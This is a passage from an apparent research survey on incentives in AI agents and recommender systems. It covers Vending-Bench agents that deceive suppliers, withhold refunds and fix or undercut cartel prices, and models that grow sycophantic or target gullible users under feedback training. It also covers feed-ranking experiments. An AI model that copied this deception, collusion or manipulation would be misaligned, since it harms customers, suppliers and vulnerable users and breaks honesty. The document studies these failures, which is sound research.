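Opus 4.8 stopped deceiving customers and suppliers, and its balance fell well below that of Opus 4.7. This doesn't by itself show that dishonesty is profitable, because Andon Labs lists other reasons for the fall. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept prices high after sales had stopped. It also paid suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did. Opus 4.7's false claims to suppliers might explain some of that last difference, but Andon Labs doesn't estimate how much.

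Withholding refunds contributed little to the result. It saved "hundreds of dollars", according to Opus 4.6's own end-of-year review, quoted by Claude World, while the model's average final balance was about $8,000. The simulation may also make such conduct look better than it would be in practice, because a real shop that withheld refunds could face disputed card payments, lost customers and legal action.

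In the Arena, GPT-5.5 finished ahead of three models that fixed prices. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its five runs and still finished last. This may be the same pattern as in Lee's simulations, where the sellers that undercut gained most from high prices.

GPT-5.6 Sol set up a price agreement and then undercut it. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of an Arena round in July 2026, in which every agent was buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so giving up one cent a bottle could win most of the sales. Sol finished about $400 ahead of Opus 5, but we can't tell from one round whether undercutting the others caused that lead.

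None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the conduct on the balances, because the models also differ in skill. A better test would run the same model with and without a rule against false claims and compare the balances.

### Whether the agents behave badly because they know it is a simulation

The models often mention in their written reasoning that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to a customer because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". If this belief caused the conduct, the same model might treat real customers better.

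But the belief can't explain everything, because Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, and the insurers were simulated just as the customers were. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids acts that are easy to detect and permits those that are harder to spot, such as quiet price agreements.

Awareness of the simulation can also lead to better behaviour. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to fix prices because doing so was "probably against the rules", and it considered what penalties the simulation might contain. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave ethical reasons for refusing. Both kinds of reasoning lead to the same behaviour in a test, but reasoning about rules and penalties gives less assurance about how a model would behave in a real market where nobody is watching. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour.

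Evidence from real shops would help, and Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Project Vend's agents were too generous to real customers rather than too harsh. They were also older models with different instructions, so any of these differences could explain the contrast with Vending-Bench.

### How much depends on the goal, the model and the counterparty

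Liang and Xu also had the three companies' flagship models negotiate with each other under the same instructions. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus in these negotiations and in the ones where each model faced itself.

| Seller | Buyer: GPT-5.2 | Buyer: Gemini-3-Pro | Buyer: Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

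Switching the buyer's model against the same seller changed the buyer's share by 18 to 25 percentage points, and switching the seller's model against the same buyer changed it by 25 to 32 points. When the patience figures went from strongly favouring the seller to strongly favouring the buyer, the buyer's average share in the mixed pairings rose by about 35 points, from 46 to 81 per cent. The goal therefore had the largest effect, but this comparison changed both sides' instructions, and an owner controls only one side's. For a single owner, the other side's model could matter as much as the goal.

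The table also shows that a model's bargaining strength depends on its role. Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against each of the three sellers, but the worst seller against every buyer. Liang and Xu rank Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest buyer in mixed pairings, with an average share of 67 per cent. That average includes its deals with Qwen3-Max as the seller, whereas Qwen3-Max's own average as a buyer includes no seller that weak.

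These figures come from a setting where agents can do little except make offers and argue for them. In Vending-Bench, agents have many more ways to raise their balance, and they behaved both honestly and dishonestly under the same permissive goal. The model mattered more there for how the agent treated customers and suppliers, but because every model had that goal, the comparison can't show how much a narrower one would have changed their behaviour.

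A model's effect on a deal may come partly from the target it was trained on. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human approval makes general-purpose models too ready to concede. They trained a selling agent on the surplus it earned from each deal, and it captured substantially more than leading general-purpose models did. Some of the gain came from finding buyers with larger budgets, which can raise total surplus, and some came from bargaining harder, which takes surplus from the buyer.

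## Language models trained on approval, sales or clicks

The agents in Vending-Bench got their goal from written instructions. Training instead builds a target into the model, often by rewarding it when the people it talks to give a thumbs-up, buy something or click.

Rewarding a language model for approval encourages answers that only seem useful as much as answers that are useful. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, so the outcome depends on which kind of answer is easier to produce. If a booking system is down, for example, only a false confirmation will please a customer who wants a ticket, and the customer may not discover that it is false until they reach the airport. A milder and more common result is sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong.

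### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human ratings makes a model more sycophantic. Developers first build a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to score well on it without straying too far from its original behaviour. In the idealised case, the probability of each answer changes like this:

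new probability is proportional to old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and agreeing answers always score one point more, or one point less, than answers that correct it. The formula then gives these rates of agreement:

| Strength (β) | Agreement scores higher, model starts at 20% | Agreement scores higher, model starts at 1% | Correction scores higher, model starts at 20% |
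|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 2.7% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 65% | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% | 1.2% |

Training a language model against a reward model can reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on whether the reward model scores accurate answers or agreeable ones higher. If the language model already assigns high probability to the correct facts, it agrees with users' mistakes less often, so training has less sycophancy to amplify.

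Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, choosing the best-scoring reply from a larger pool produced more agreement, and on the rest it produced less.

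Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the table's first case, a penalty of one point would hold agreement at 20 per cent. But the developer must be able to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the remedy in training.

### How much people prefer to be agreed with

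Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this bias in three datasets in which people chose between answers. They used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

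| Collection | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining they had asked | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement with the user is weak, and some of it is harmless because the user was often right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people judged answers to their own questions and strongly favoured agreement with wrong moral claims. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters are most biased when they wrote the question, since they may share its mistake. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture but doesn't test it, because the collections differ in many other ways.

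Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on instructions favouring each of 20 values, and on instructions favouring the opposite of each value. Wrongful agreement averaged 39.9 per cent when the instructions favoured the values and 36.9 per cent when they favoured the opposites. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 random values had mixed effects.

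### Training on users' own feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users reward harmful answers. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small model with prior safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

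Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The model encouraged addictions in therapy-style chats, left out the risks when users asked whether to try something dangerous, and endorsed extreme political views. When a booking tool failed, it told users their booking had gone through.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they gave high ratings when the model encouraged their harmful habits. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else sound advice.

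The incentive to single out gameable users is strong. Suppose encouraging a gameable user gains as much as encouraging any other user loses. Encouraging everyone then produces a net gain only if more than half of users are gameable, but encouraging only the gameable ones produces a gain however few they are. A platform might similarly mistreat only the users who wouldn't retaliate, as discussed in the game-theory section. Here, training produced a similar policy without anyone designing it.

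The model identified gameable users from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In tests where half of users were gameable, Williams and colleagues replaced the notes on gullibility with signs of a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned even faster. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model could distinguish them only by the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent with the others.

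The remedies worked poorly:

- Adding standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harm. It did improve scores on standard safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was solved.
- Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, for instance by questioning the weather at their destination.
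- Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. With 2 per cent of users gameable, the trained model's scores matched the original's.

The model was small by today's standards, but the harm also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails.

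### Training to win customers, voters and readers

Models can also be trained to win approval in a market. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each of whom compared two versions of each text and chose one. Training then made the models more likely to produce the winning texts. In the variant shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

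The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50 per cent. GPT-4o checked the texts for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
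| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading texts became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. Another raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80.

The published summary makes the results sound larger than they are. Its 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of social media posts. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. The sales results are particularly weak. In a test of 1,024 products, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13 and Llama's from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Chance is much less likely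 to explain Qwen's rise on social media, from about 17 posts to 49.

Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading, so greater popularity doesn't always come with more misleading content. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by demographics such as age and income instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average.

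### What simulated users can show about real ones

An experiment with a simulated audience can show what training will do if people respond in a certain way, but not how many people actually respond that way. Williams and colleagues' result holds even if only a small minority do, which makes it harder to dismiss, but the total harm still depends on the size of that minority.

El and Zou checked one result with people, who compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), almost exactly its win rate with simulated buyers. But the participants never received a product. A real customer who was promised a silicone case could return it or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise fabricated claims. Their simulation probably overstates how much false claims increase sales where buyers can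 check them, and is more realistic for claims that nobody checks.

Experiments with people also support the assumption that users reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked to an assistant about personal conflicts. Those who used a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict than those who used a less sycophantic one. Yet they rated their model's answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return. A developer who measured success by ratings or return visits would have chosen the sycophantic model.

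### GPT-4o in April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked. An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

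OpenAI's automated tests of the update gave good results, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small A/B test liked it, and OpenAI released the update largely for that reason. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it mostly measured the same kind of approval that the new reward had raised. It could hardly have shown that this approval no longer matched what was good for users.

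The company withdrew the update within days:

- Thursday 24 April: the release began, and it was complete the next day.
- Sunday 27 April: OpenAI concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions that night.
- Monday 28 April: it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users tire of. It may help less when people keep trusting and returning to an assistant that gives them bad advice, as participants in the conflict experiments expected to do.

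This is the clearest case of a changed reward harming a widely used product, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also said that memory, which lets the assistant draw on past conversations, sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

In a similar later test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question raised wrongful agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile raised agreement without changing the model's training, so a developer that corrected the training reward could still have a sycophantic product. However, the profiles and questions were synthetic, and the questions were designed to provoke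 agreement.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. If a developer trains the chatbot to maximise the length of conversations, every message after the user says goodbye raises its score. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two selves, a feed has no signal for when the user's reflective self has had enough. A goodbye provides almost exactly that signal, so it is harder to excuse keeping the user talking as a misreading of what she wants.

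*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how six companion apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, respond when a user says goodbye. A GPT model played a human user, exchanged four messages with the companion, and then sent a message like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and identified six manipulative tactics. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, others pressed the user with questions, and others carried on as though the user hadn't said goodbye.

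A reward for longer conversations could produce these replies, but so could an instruction to act like a needy partner or imitation of how people write to each other, so the replies aren't enough to identify the apps' targets.

### Assistants that carry advertising

Advertising adds a sponsor whose interests may conflict with the user's. Suppose the best laptop for a user would leave her $40 better off than a sponsored one, and the sponsor pays the assistant's owner $30 per sale. If the assistant maximises the owner's income plus w times the user's gain, it recommends the sponsored laptop whenever w is below 0.75. She may still be happy with the laptop because she never sees the better one, so her rating may not correct the bias.

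*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a monopoly assistant whose owner chooses the quality of answers, the amount of advertising and the subscription price together. Advertising makes the service less valuable to users, but better answers can make the advertising more valuable to the owner, so improving the assistant doesn't by itself remove the incentive to carry advertisements. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a privacy risk. Search advertisers bid on keywords, but advertisers who bid on individual chatbot queries might gain access to sensitive messages.

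Users may be able to counter some of this bias themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four experiments by Wu, Liu and colleagues on how models handle conflicts of interest, using twelve models. Adding a request of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) to the user's message removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model. This protects only users who suspect a bias and know what to ask for, and it did not work when the sponsored product was harmful.

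## Experiments that change what a feed ranks for

Most of the language-model experiments relied on simulated customers, but feed researchers have tested different rankings on real users. The two main ways to do this without a platform's cooperation are to pay people to use one of the platform's own settings, such as a newest-first feed, and to ask them to install a browser extension that rearranges or hides posts before they appear on screen. An extension doesn't change the platform's ranking formula, but it can work like adding a term to it. For example, pushing every hostile post far down the feed has much the same result as giving predicted hostility a very large negative weight.

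These studies usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people or posts differ. If the differences follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

### What engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two rankings of tweets for 806 American Twitter users during two weeks in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant rated both sets, mixed together in random order. The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from newest-first.

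| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 SD |

Among political tweets, 62 per cent of those chosen by the engagement ranking expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the newest ones.

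Overall, users wanted the engagement ranking's tweets slightly more than the newest-first selection, so engagement was of some use as a proxy for what they would choose on reflection. By that benchmark, the ranking served them about equally well or a little better overall, but worse on political tweets, where they preferred the newest-first selection.

Milli and colleagues built a third ranking from users' answers. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten of the roughly twenty they had collected. This ranking contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained, and fewer tweets came from that side. A feed that gives people what they say they want may therefore show them less disagreement.

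Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores. As a partial remedy, Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random. The resulting selection satisfied users equally well, contained much less hostility and avoided the side effect. But nobody used either version as a feed, so the study can't show how much time people would have spent on them. Another limitation is that half of the available tweets came from the engagement ranking.

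### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) measured what a platform loses when users see less abuse. The researchers recruited 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter or YouTube on a computer. After a two-week baseline, a browser extension began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group. It hid anything that a program predicted more than three in ten people would call toxic, which was 7 per cent of posts, comments and replies.

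Over six weeks, this group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook than the control group, a fall of 9 per cent. They also saw 2.3 fewer advertisements a day on Facebook (27 per cent) and 0.5 fewer on Twitter (6 per cent). At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand views, the lost Facebook views were worth about 65 cents per user over the six weeks. Although that amount is small, few firms would willingly give up a quarter of their advertising views.

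The extension might have reduced engagement simply by disrupting a finely tuned feed, whatever posts it hid. To check, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, who saw posts outside any platform's feed. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18 per cent. Toxicity itself therefore seems to attract clicks.

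People who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mostly other social media. A platform that hides toxic posts when its rivals don't may therefore lose users' time to those rivals. If all platforms hid such posts, users would have fewer places to find them, and each platform might lose less.

The posts users wrote were also less toxic, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from another large experiment, in which users shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind, and only partly because they became less likely to share the toxic ones they saw.

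### Political attitudes

Many researchers suspect that feeds cause affective polarisation, or dislike of supporters of the other party. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

In one of the largest early experiments, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Attitudes also didn't change in two related experiments, one that reduced reshared posts and one that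 reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, which the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* also describes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer an explanation for these null results. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to newest-first, and paid them to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using newest-first before the study, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

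Switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on opinions.

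The difference may come from whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists, and those who had just switched to it began following more conservative activists. A newest-first feed shows posts from all the accounts a user follows, so people who later turn the algorithm off still see posts from the accounts they found through it. Meta's users had already spent years with the algorithm, so removing it could have no effect even if it had changed their views earlier. But people who choose a newest-first feed may differ from others in ways the survey didn't record, such as wanting more control over what they see, and may react differently to the same posts.

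This change of opinion is hard to count as a loss to the user. Neither switch affected life satisfaction or dislike of the other party. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of an engagement target, because X's algorithmic feed adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and X's owner may want things other than engagement.

An experiment on X in the summer of 2024 controlled more precisely which posts people saw. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to check political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. The 1,256 participants used their normal feed for three days. For the next seven days,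 a browser extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more for others, while control groups kept the normal feed.

| Change | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 degrees |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 degrees |

The effects are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for moving posts down runs from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. Users shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger (by about 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by about 4 points) while scrolling. These differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

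### Five alternative rankings over six months

A week is too short to show whether such effects last. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the longest of these experiments, from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. They chose three of the rankings through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' normal feeds, and each of the others got one of these changes:

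- Moving up posts and comments that a program rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- Doing the same, but also moving down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- Replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- Replacing political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value, a form of bridging-based ranking.
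- Adding news, on subjects that interested the user, from 95 credible sources of varied politics.

Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. For comparison, the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. Only two rankings had statistically significant effects on their own: adding news (0.044 SD) and moving good posts up and bad ones down (0.042 SD).

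Such a small effect could be due to chance. Stray and colleagues had ten main outcomes, and a study that tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5 per cent level has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one significant effect even when there are none. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the change was similar in size to what Piccardi and colleagues found, although they measured only warmth towards the other party. A small real effect seems more likely than none. The effect didn't extend to support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news. Even the group that got extra news didn't know significantly more about it.

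### How much a different ranking costs the owner

The table gives the effects on active time in the two experiments that lasted at least six weeks and changed particular kinds of post.

| Change | Platform | Effect on time per user per day |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding toxic posts | Facebook | −1.3 minutes |
| Average of the five alternative rankings | Facebook | −0.37 minutes |
| Average of the five alternative rankings | Reddit | −0.20 minutes |
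| Average of the five alternative rankings | X | +0.32 minutes |

On X, every alternative ranking except the one based on approval by both parties appeared to increase time spent, which suggests that the existing feed wasn't already maximising it. X may have been pursuing something else, or predicting badly what keeps people on the site. In either case, as Stray and colleagues argue, a platform's existing ranking isn't necessarily the best available for its business.

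The shorter X experiment also seems to have reduced engagement only slightly, if at all. Piccardi and colleagues' preprint reports no significant effect on time, likes or reposts. ScienceBlog, describing the version published in *Science* in 2025, says that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The Decoder also reports a slight fall in engagement.

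These losses are much closer to those in Besbes and colleagues' model, where a patient firm gives up almost nothing, than to the example in which better content cuts viewing by four-fifths. But the fall in time spent can understate the loss of income. When toxic posts disappeared from Facebook, advertising views fell by three times the percentage that time spent did. With all these changes, the platform still ranked most of the feed by engagement. An owner that abandoned engagement ranking altogether would probably lose more, since Meta's newest-first feeds reduced use substantially.

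### Whether users are better off

A user who spends less time on a feed might be missing something she values or escaping something she dislikes. To tell which, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked people in their survey experiment how much they would have to be paid to read similar posts again. They found weak evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one. They found no such difference for a post with swearing, which people rated as more entertaining than a cleaner version. Toxic posts may therefore raise engagement without harming all readers equally, or at all. The paper's abstract originally said that engagement and welfare are not necessarily aligned, but the May 2026 revision leaves this out.

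A later experiment by some of the same economists found that hiding toxic posts can worsen users' mental health. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) studied 664 people and used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit from some of them for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression in that group rose by 0.15 SD compared with the control groups, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms did not worsen in a control group for which the extension hid a similar number of posts at random, so seeing fewer posts doesn't explain the result.

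The most likely explanation in the data is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD. A user learns from a friend's angry post what people around her are arguing about, and without it she may feel left out. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users rather than large accounts. It was close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics instead of personal ties.

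This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The effect is large for a change that most users would hardly notice. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being with a far larger sample, although they mostly moved or replaced posts instead of hiding toxic ones. The result also contrasts with experiments on leaving a platform altogether. Allcott and colleagues found that giving up Facebook for four weeks in 2018 raised people's reported well-being by 0.09 SD. The two findings could both be true if, for instance, users suffer from comparing themselves with others on Facebook but gain from following their friends' quarrels.

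People in the six-month experiment also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. Most of this came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Adding news was also one of the two changes that clearly reduced polarisation, so a target can benefit society while making the feed a little worse for the person using it. A ranking based only on users' satisfaction would not account for that benefit to others.

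It is easiest to argue that recommendations benefit users where people pay for the service. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) studied two million American Netflix users. They used differences in the titles that Netflix had recommended to similar people to build a statistical model of what each person would watch with and without a recommendation. To test the model, they compared its predictions with the results of an experiment in which Netflix randomly showed some users more or fewer titles from certain categories, and found a correlation of 0.86.

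The model then gave estimates of how much engagement would fall if Netflix replaced its current system:

| Replacement | Fall in engagement |
|---|---|
| The older type of personalised system that Netflix used about ten years earlier | 4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | 12% |
| Random titles | 16% |

Much of the advantage came from matching titles to the right people, as one would expect if recommendations save users from searching among some 7,000 titles. But the estimates measure viewing, not welfare. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the extra viewing could come from a better first episode or from a fifth one that is more "moreish", leaving viewers wanting another. For a similar reason, Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value to users. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

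Even a user's willingness to pay for an app can be a poor measure of what it adds to her life. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Many would have demanded payment to give up the app alone, but would have paid to make it disappear for everyone, themselves included. Suppose a student would be $10 better off if nobody had the app, but $40 worse off as the only one of her friends without it. She would use it every day and demand $40 to quit alone, so an economist would conclude that it is worth $40 to her. But the $40 measures the harm of being left out, which exists only because her friends use the app. An experiment that changes one student's ranking can't reveal this kind of loss.

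### Why the results differ

The effect Milli and colleagues found is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' null result. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about the other side straight after reading a tweet, while Gauthier and colleagues asked about the parties in general after seven weeks. A tweet can annoy someone briefly without changing what they think of a whole party.

The participants also differed. All were volunteers, and many had agreed to install software that tracked their browsing, which people who worry about privacy would refuse. About 62 per cent of the people in the six-month experiment were Democrats or leaned Democratic. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, the algorithm seemed to change the opinions of Republicans and independents but not of Democrats, so a mostly Democratic sample could have missed the effect. People also drop out of long experiments. Stray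 and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, although those who dropped out didn't differ significantly from those who stayed.

Browser extensions work only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. If participants did half of their scrolling on a phone, and the effect is proportional to exposure, the full effect of the alternative rankings on the gap between the parties would be about 3 degrees instead of 1.5, which is still modest.

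The hardest problem is that each experiment changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. A participant's friends still saw and shared what the old ranking showed them, and creators still earned their audience from that ranking. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more, because less polarised users share posts that are less polarising and creators would adapt to the new ranking. This is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate whatever the new ranking rewards, such as by presenting partisan attacks as reasoned argument.

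Hiding toxic posts might do less harm if a platform hid them from everyone. If users feel lonely because they miss arguments their friends can see, they would miss less once nobody saw those arguments. Measuring this would require changing the ranking for whole communities at once, including the people who write the posts, and only the platforms can do that.

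## Studies of real prices, pay, supplier terms and care

The feed experiments randomly assigned people to different rankings, but nobody randomly assigned the petrol stations, landlords, drivers and patients in this section. Firms chose when to adopt these systems, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them by other methods, each of which leaves other explanations open. In most cases, researchers also have to infer the system's target because the owner hasn't published it.

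### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority, which passes the data on to apps and websites for drivers. Researchers and rival stations' pricing software can therefore follow prices closely. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) estimates its effect on margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

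They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour that the software would be likely to cause. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in their own *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe four signs:

- how many times a day the station changes its price
- how quickly it responds to a rival's price change
- how it responds to changes in the price of crude oil
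- how it responds to local weather

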